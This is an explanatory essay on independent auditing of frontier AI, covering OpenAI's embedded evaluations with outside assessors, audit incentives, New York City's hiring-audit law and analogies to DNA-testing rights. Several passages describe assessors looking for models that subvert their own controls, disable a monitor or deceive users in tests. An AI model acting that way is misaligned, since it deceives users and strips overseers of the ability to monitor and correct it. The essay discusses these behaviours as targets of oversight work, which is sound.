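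Apollo will investigate the broadest question. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for "subversion", in which a model tries to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of a successor. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length in his newsletter thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims by OpenAI: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

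The claim about internal use is the easiest to refute, because one clear transcript of a model disabling its monitor would be enough. Confirming it is much harder. If Apollo can see only the records from agreed periods, finding nothing in them is little evidence about the other months. OpenAI can also withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

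METR will study a single run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. METR can set its own priorities and devise its own experiments within that run. OpenAI sensibly offered its largest run, where new kinds of misbehaviour might well appear first. A second assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour, but in November the two sides had only a preliminary agreement and still had to settle the assessment's scope.

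Transluce will check OpenAI's tests. If OpenAI reports that a model deceived users in none of its test conversations, for example, Transluce could read the transcripts to see whether any of them gave the model a reason to deceive. It has six weeks, which is short, especially over Christmas. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would include studying how test results affect the decision to release a model.

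Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. The work could make models safer without showing outsiders whether OpenAI's claims are true.

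### Interviews, redactions and disputes

OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can learn from its staff. Apollo may interview employees on an OpenAI-approved list, and must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. NPR reports that if someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other people.

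Apollo also needs independent evidence or a company attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that the fact is true, before it can publish something an employee says. If an engineer mentions that one of the monitors was off for two weeks in June, and June falls within the agreed period, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true and embarrassing fact out of the report when Apollo has no other proof.

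Redactions work similarly. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and another on testing, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding, but not because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency". Assessors had no such right under the 2025 contract terms. Readers may still be unable to check a conclusion, but they should know that information has been removed.

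Transluce also controls its own report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The additional restriction on what it can publish about internal-only models could matter more. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception in a model used only by the company's engineers, it could not publish this. It would still give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the problem would reach people with some authority over the company.

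The same committee hears disputes. Transluce takes a disagreement over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that does not settle the matter, it can also go to the committee directly. This is better than having to accept the first answer, but everyone who can overrule OpenAI's staff belongs to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The general protocols in OpenAI's announcement also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually delay a person's move between two organisations when one could benefit from what the person learned at the other. They can keep secrets from reaching a rival, and can make an assessor more independent if they stop people from joining a company soon after criticising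 it.

### The agreements and the promise

None of this gives assessors the access an employee normally has. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor with Slack access could see whether engineers had worried about a test before the company reported a good result. It would also see much private and commercial material unrelated to safety, so a developer has a reasonable case for restricting the search, though a weaker one for refusing it entirely.

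METR had asked for more in October, when it proposed a method for alignment assessments that would try to establish the worst a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, it wrote that independent experimenters would ideally get code and infrastructure access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

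OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR would have considerable freedom to look for problems in the one run it assesses, and it could find a serious one. But we could not infer from a clean result how OpenAI's other models behave, or whether the causes of earlier incidents remain.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's September principles had included checking whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case, and the yearly audit in Illinois will concentrate on compliance. The pilots will examine the models in more depth than the Illinois audit is likely to, but will leave out most of the compliance checks that audit is meant to provide.

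The critics disagree about how much this matters. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation is not independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of its scope or can set different terms for each assessor. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, considers the collaborations reasonable if they lead to broader ones. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He is glad that OpenAI signed agreements with credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks it has not kept Altman's promise.

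OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns. Ahmad said that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Both points have some merit, since the access is deeper than OpenAI's evaluators usually had and a first attempt should probably start small. But there were no standards when Altman made his promise either, so their absence does not explain why the agreements commit OpenAI to less.

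### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was negotiating these contracts, it fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the firings on 1 October and said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The researchers gave a different account a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations.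 The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he understood this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

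OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also repeated its commitment to embedding outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, and has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts.

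The episode matters for embedded assessment whichever account is true. If the researchers leaked secrets, OpenAI has a reason to control conversations with outsiders. But other employees do not know exactly what the three did wrong, so an engineer with doubts about a test might avoid an assessor even when the rules allow them to talk. An engineer who is not on the approved list would have more reason to hesitate, because OpenAI would learn that they had approached the assessor.

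According to thezvi, all three now regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. Balesni recalled that in his last week there, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised the access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

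### When the developer says no

Suppose that, three weeks into its work, Transluce asks for transcripts from a model outside the few it agreed to study. The agreement lets OpenAI decide whether to provide them. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to the executives and the committee, and its final report will say what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce would probably gain little by suing, since a refusal would not obviously break the agreement. Hugging Face, which is not a party to the agreement, could not use it to request the transcripts.

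With a right to testing, the developer would have to convince someone outside the company that its refusal was justified. A judge can order a DNA test over a prosecutor's objection, and the FRONTIER Act would fine a developer that denied a verifier access. The decision could still go against the tester, for example if Transluce had no good reason to want those transcripts or OpenAI had a good reason to protect them.

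An assessor can refuse to sign a bad contract, or leave and explain why. That gives the better-known organisations some bargaining power, because OpenAI wants their names on its assessments, but an assessor that leaves loses its access. Reuters reports that after the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said OpenAI's edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

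## The case against relying on outside auditors

METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but the risk of discouraging future invitations still affected how it wrote the report. Sceptics doubt that an auditor paid by the developer would be more candid. CNBC (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that such an auditor must wonder "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report.

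If auditors are too timid, their audit may be worse than none. Readers of an unaudited system card know they are taking the developer's word for its contents, but an auditor's name on the cover may persuade them that someone has checked. Critics call it "audit-washing" when developers use an audit to make a product look safer or fairer than the evidence justifies.

An outside audit can mislead without anyone lying. Suppose a developer claims fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 1,000 runs and promises in its safety framework to "review agent behaviour before release". The auditor reads the minutes, confirms that the review took place and reports that the company complied. The company can then truthfully call itself independently audited, although nobody outside it has run the model. Some real developers promise even less in their frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'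 *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the Illinois law, quotes a commitment that begins "we may also solicit external expert input".

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a rare chance to see how mandatory AI audits turn out. Since July 2023, employers that use software to score or sort job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

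The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that scores 0.3 under this law as long as the audit is published, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

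Employers largely decide for themselves whether they need an audit. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that counts the software's score for more than the interview is therefore covered, while one that rents the same software but says it weighs the two equally is not. Applicants cannot see how an employer weighs the score, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge its decision.

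*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how much information reached the public in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

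These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their use was exempt. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this situation "null compliance": outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that should have and didn't. (The sample came largely from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.)

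The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well recommend this, because the study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a bad published ratio could cost much more.

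Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 bias audits of hiring tools they could find by early November 2024. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers did sometimes publish unflattering results. The worse problem was that some auditors had used a random number generator to produce the scores of made-up applicants. Random scores will usually be about equal for every group, however biased the real tool is.

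Missing data could hide bias too. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an acceptable ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it advanced 45 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

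Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing result.

A competent regulator might have caught much of this. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law up to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but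 when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the city has since given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect closer attention to AI-driven decisions. The law was loosely drafted and the city has barely enforced it so far, so a stricter version might have done better.

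Frontier AI laws avoid some of these mistakes. A developer cannot escape the Illinois audit by describing its decisions differently, because the duty depends on computing power and revenue. Illinois officials will also receive a redacted copy of every report, so they should notice if one is missing. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York City's rules left auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Illinois leaves much of that open too. If its officials cannot tell a good audit from a bad one, careful auditors will lose business to cheaper, less careful ones.

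### Too few people who can do the work

When Illinois was considering its law, trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress objected that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will create expertise. New York City's experience with its hiring law partly supports this reply. Within 16 months of that law taking effect, Gerchick and colleagues could find work by 11 auditors, but much of it was poor.

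Funding for frontier evaluation has quickly become easier to raise. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. CNBC reported that by August 2026 METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in funding.

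People are harder to come by. METR had about 30 staff when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it in April, and still had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

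Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will occupy six people for four months, or two person-years. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord underwent four such assessments a year, the work would require roughly 48 people full-time, about as many as METR employs in all roles. That is a small number for an industry this rich, but the work is specialised and developers are competing for the same people. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Even economists and philosophers are leaving universities for the developers. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics or philosophy, according to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026).

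Proper evaluation may also require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, physical safety and other subjects, according to Center for Democracy and Technology guidelines reported by Jefferson Public Radio. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, because interacting agents introduce many more sources of variation. More auditors will not help much with this loss of accuracy until evaluation methods improve.

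The shortage of qualified auditors also makes independence harder to protect. Many of the people best able to audit OpenAI have worked at OpenAI or a competitor, or might want to. Barring anyone who recently worked at a developer would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it might also exclude a large share of qualified auditors.

The trade groups' objection looks weak for compliance audits, since accounting and consulting firms already know how to compare records with written commitments. It is much stronger for tests of the models themselves. If a legislature required deep technical audits of every developer next year, the audits would probably be shallow.

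### When a test becomes a licence

Mandatory testing might also turn into licensing, with no company able to release a model until an official approved it. Something like this happened in June 2026, when the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI had no defined safety standard it could meet to release the model. Hashim calls this a licensing regime and dislikes the improvisation, but thinks the government was right to act.

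The administration also drew up a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models but told the few companies it had briefed that it would not publish the framework, according to Semafor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Some people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process.

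Even a voluntary test can favour large companies. If customers come to expect a government review, a developer that has never met the reviewers is at a disadvantage, even if its model is safer. Large companies can also more easily pay for audits and wait for approval.

The largest developers have supported several of these rules. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois Act and California's laws on AI auditors, and OpenAI's head of global affairs told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that he supported its licensed verifiers. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. The companies' support is poor evidence of their motives, because a company that already pays for outside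 testing will want its competitors to pay too, whether it cares about safety or market share. The industry is also divided. New York State first passed its RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

The licensing objection is strongest against rules that require approval before release. It is weaker in Illinois, where an auditor cannot delay a model. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two, because a verifier's warning of imminent catastrophe could lead to a suspension order. Thierer's complaint about secrecy is persuasive, but the government could address it by publishing the criteria while keeping the tests.

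Nobody has good figures on how much testing slows development. Hatheway argues that testing could speed up adoption by making people trust AI more, and cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. But the survey does not show that an auditor's report would make them less wary.

### Testing by government

A government institute would not depend on developers for income. It could test competing developers' models in the same way and review dangerous results that nobody would want to give to a private firm. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

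But these agreements are voluntary, so the center, like a private evaluator, has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. It describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. It also concentrates on national security risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, so a customer worried about an agent that deletes the wrong files would probably have to look elsewhere.

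Politics is a bigger problem. The Trump administration reorganised the center, and industry sources told The New York Times that it had been "sidelined", as Hatheway recounts. Two White House offices reportedly decided to hold back GPT-5.6. A president who wants American companies to move faster could discourage awkward tests or keep the results secret, and one quarrelling with a company could do the opposite. Outsiders would find either hard to detect if the criteria and findings were confidential.

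Public employees also make mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged errors in its evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*, which does not specify the errors.

A statute could end the reliance on voluntary cooperation, as the EU's has. Political control is harder to fix, so Hatheway prefers a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding from government and philanthropy. Such a network would be expensive and would still need a legal right of access to unreleased models.

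### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

Supporters of private auditing mostly accept the criticism about incentives and propose changing those incentives. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He wants the government to license auditors. California's new registry is a milder step that will help officials and customers see who offers audits, but being listed is little evidence that an auditor does good work.

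Conflict-of-interest rules address some of the remaining concerns. METR says it tries to reduce its conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its reports. It refuses payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. The evaluations METR lists as having "no company involvement" are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish model weights. For most leading American models, an evaluator that falls out with the developer loses access to the model, however well funded the evaluator is.

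Under pooled funding, which Anthropic favours in the long run, developers would not pay their auditors directly. For now, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. Even with a pool, an auditor would still have an incentive to please the developer if the developer could choose a different auditor the next year.

If a regulator chose the auditor at random from a list of qualified organisations and paid it a fixed fee from a pool, a lenient report could not win the auditor its next job. *Null Compliance* cites earlier evidence of the problem from research on air pollution, which found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act uses random assignment.

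Choosing auditors at random works best when there are many to choose from, and few organisations can audit frontier AI. Apollo and Goodfire, for example, could not easily do each other's work, so the regulator would have to draw only from the organisations suited to the question, and there might be just two or three. It should also recheck a sample of the finished audits, as the Comptroller did in New York, because auditors can be careless even when they have no client to please.

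## Whether a threshold would block the AI tests that matter

Few specialists can do this testing, and rechecking finished audits would take some of them away from testing new claims. A threshold showing, which requires requesters to present some evidence first, would save specialists' time by turning away people who have no idea what a test might find. But the developer may hold the evidence a requester needs. For example, a researcher who doubts a developer's claim of fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 1,000 runs could make a strong case with the developer's logs, but would have little need for the test if they already had those logs.

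The Illinois Act, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act do not make a test depend on a reasonable probability of a different result, and California and New York do not require audits. Applying the DNA standard to AI is therefore only an analogy.

Courts that decide requests for DNA testing partly avoid the problem of missing evidence by assuming that the result will favour the prisoner. Someone reviewing a request to test an AI system could likewise assume that the test will contradict the developer's claim, and then consider whether that would change a decision. Or the reviewer could require evidence that a bad result is reasonably likely. A reviewer could approve a test under one of these rules and refuse the same test under the other.

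### A test worth running that a threshold would refuse

Suppose a developer is about to release a model based on a safety claim that has a 2% chance of being false. A test would detect a false claim 80% of the time, but would also wrongly flag 5% of true claims. The test costs 1 unit, a needless delay costs 50 and an undetected false claim costs 1,000. These numbers are invented.

Of 1,000 claims like this one, 20 would be false, and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 true claims. In total, it would flag 65 claims (6.5%), of which 16 (about 25%) would be false.

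If every alarm leads to a delay that averts the harm, the 16 detections save 16,000 units. Subtracting 2,450 for the 49 needless delays and 1,000 for the tests leaves a net benefit of 12,550, or about 12.5 per test, so the tests are well worth running.

A rule requiring a 10% chance of an adverse result would block the test, because the chance is only 6.5%. The requester would have to show that the claim had at least a 6.7% chance of being false, more than three times the true figure. The rule also favours worse tests. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 10%, the chance of an adverse result would rise to 11.4% and the request would succeed, although the test would be worth only about 10 units.

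A reviewer who considered whether an alarm would change the release decision would allow the original test. Before any test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 20 units (2% of 1,000) and delaying it has an expected loss of about 49, so a sensible developer would release it. After an alarm, the expected loss from releasing rises to about 246 and the expected loss from delaying falls to about 38, so the same developer would wait. The developer would release despite an alarm only if the claim's chance of being false before the test was below about 0.3%.

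This second rule still screens out pointless requests. If an undetected false claim caused a loss of only 100 units, a developer would do better to release the model even after an alarm, so the test could not change the decision. The glove in the invented robbery was a similar case.

The rule needs two additions, however. It must account for the test's price, because a test costing 20 units would lose money here even though an alarm would change the decision. The reviewer would also have to consider what a reasonable developer would do, because a stubborn one could defeat any request by announcing that it would release the model whatever the result.

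People will also disagree about the inputs. A developer racing a competitor may put the harm from a needless delay far above 50 units, but an alarm would still change the decision until that harm reached about 327 units, almost a third of the harm from a false claim. The 2% figure is harder to defend, because the developer has most of the evidence about it.

### Where the comparison with DNA fails

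The strongest argument for a threshold in DNA cases is that a jury has already heard the evidence and convicted the prisoner. No court has examined a developer's system card, so a threshold for AI testing would have no verdict to protect. Limited resources are still a reason for a threshold, but they justify much less restriction.

Evidence from a crime stays the same if someone stores it properly, and the belt that Rodney Reed wants tested is still relevant after twelve years. An AI model, however, may be out of use before a reviewer has decided whether anyone can test it. A developer could answer every request by saying that the next version fixes the fault, so the right to testing would have to cover the current version, even if the requester first complained about an earlier one.

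An AI model may serve millions of people, while a DNA test bears on one verdict, and this is a reason to set a lower threshold for AI tests than DNA law does. For an AI test, "a different result" could mean a later release, stronger safeguards or a hospital's decision not to buy the product. If only the release decision counted, the rule would exclude every model already on sale.

AI tests are weak, which is a reason for more caution. In the invented rape case, one DNA exclusion was enough to justify an acquittal. In the AI example, an alarm raises the probability that the claim is false from 2% to only 25%, so three in four alarms are mistaken. The sensible response will often be to run another test before release. A reviewer should count that as a changed decision, because requiring one test to settle the matter would exclude most AI tests.

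### Source code in criminal trials

Criminal courts have had to decide what a defendant must show to inspect secret software. Some crime samples contain tiny amounts of DNA from several people, so an analyst cannot identify a match directly. "Probabilistic genotyping" programs estimate how many times more likely the data would be if the mixture included the suspect's DNA than if it came only from unrelated people.

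One such program, TrueAllele, belongs to Cybergenetics, which treats the program's source code as a trade secret. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the company counted 20 unsuccessful attempts by defence teams to get the code. Cybergenetics lists refusals by courts in New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

Corey Pickett won access to TrueAllele's code in New Jersey. Police had arrested him after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask that officers found along his escape route. His lawyers wanted an expert to examine the code before the judge decided whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence.

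Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert read the code under video surveillance and take notes only by hand. A breach of these terms would bring an automatic $1 million fine. The company's co-founder estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take about eight and a half years. The expert objected that he also needed to run the code and consult other specialists. The company later dropped some conditions, but the two sides could not agree, and in 2020 the trial judge refused Pickett's request.

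In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It held that a defendant in Pickett's position who shows a "particularized need" can get the code and its development records under a protective order. The judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis (including any support from experts), how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else relevant to the case. The defendant does not have to show that the code probably contains a serious error or that finding one would lead to an acquittal.

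Pickett met this standard without seeing the code. His expert explained how software defects could distort the results. The court pointed to errors that reviewers had found in a breathalyser and in two other genotyping programs, FST and STRmix, after courts gave them access. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), two experts who made a similar argument in another TrueAllele case, wrote that flaws in these technologies often went undiscovered until someone reviewed the code for a court.

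This reduces the circularity but does not remove it. Pickett could rely on reviews that earlier courts had ordered, but the first person to challenge a new kind of AI system would have none, and a strict threshold could prevent anyone from getting one.

General error rates only partly fill the gap. Heimdahl and Matthews expected six flaws per 1,000 lines of code, which implies about 1,000 in TrueAllele. The program therefore almost certainly has flaws, but this estimate does not show how many would change a match, let alone affect Pickett's case.

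The findings of earlier reviews are also disputed. Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that testing, not code review, had exposed the problems in FST and STRmix, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). STRmix (2021) objected that the briefs in the case contained errors about its software.

Testing a program without examining its code can sometimes answer the question more easily. In May 2023, a federal judge in Pennsylvania found TrueAllele reliable in the case of a defendant named Anderson. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an account by a witness for TrueAllele, describes running five publicly available programs on the same data from a gun. All five linked the gun to Anderson, but their figures ranged from about 1,700 to 17 trillion, so they are better evidence for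 the link than for any particular number. A reviewer could reasonably order a test like this first and examine the code if doubt remained.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates large online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a right to data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains the two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform itself for data that is already public. For internal data, they apply under Article 40(4) to a national regulator, which vets them first.

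Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, and need it for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. They do not have to show that the platform has probably done something wrong. If a probability threshold were the main obstacle to independent checks, this right should work fairly well.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, a subject the European Commission was already investigating. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Ireland's regulator, which handles TikTok, refused the request in February 2026 because it had failed five of seven conditions.

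For example, the team's members worked full-time at universities, but the team had not proved that they qualified as researchers because its documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. The team had also not justified the data and time periods well enough. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and compare the process to a legal case with an "incredibly high burden of proof".

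Other applicants had little more success in the first year. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data and none had obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In mid-September regulators had still approved none, according to notes on a conference talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Some of this delay comes from everyone learning a new procedure, but paperwork requirements can evidently block requests as thoroughly as evidence requirements.

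Bruns reports that applicants also have to imagine what internal data a platform might hold before they can ask for it. Platforms must publish catalogues of this data, but European Union rules don't require these to be exhaustive and sensibly let researchers request data that no catalogue mentions. Successful applicants still depend on the platform to provide accurate data. At a Paris meeting in November, a Commission official recommended checking it against other sources, such as court documents and transparency reports, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

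Access to public data depends heavily on who decides the requests, and a threshold that looks modest can become severe when the company under examination applies it. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, partly over researchers' access. *Digital Services Act*, a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that X had rejected researchers who could not prove they would use the data solely to study systemic risks. The Commission held that the law does not require such proof, and it treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay. TikTok, by contrast, approved about three-quarters of the requests it received, according to Bruns.

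Researchers can at least challenge a refusal in court. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before Hungary's elections. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) say the ruling confirmed that researchers have an individual right to such data. The nonprofit had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue.

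Article 40 will soon apply to an AI product. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties, which include independent audits and data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function. A researcher might use the data to study how ChatGPT answers questions about an election. But Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not let them order tests of the model, so it would do little to help someone who doubted a claim about a coding agent.

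### What should set off a test

A request is only one possible trigger, and the others do not require an outsider to show anything.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Covers developers whom nobody suspects | The developer can prepare, and may change the system afterwards |
| Random selection | The developer cannot predict which claims testers will check | Most tests go to claims that nobody has reason to doubt |
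| Incident | There is already evidence of a fault | The harm may already have happened, and someone must decide what counts as an incident |
| Request | Uses what customers, researchers and injured people know | Can overwhelm testers, and misses faults that outsiders cannot see |

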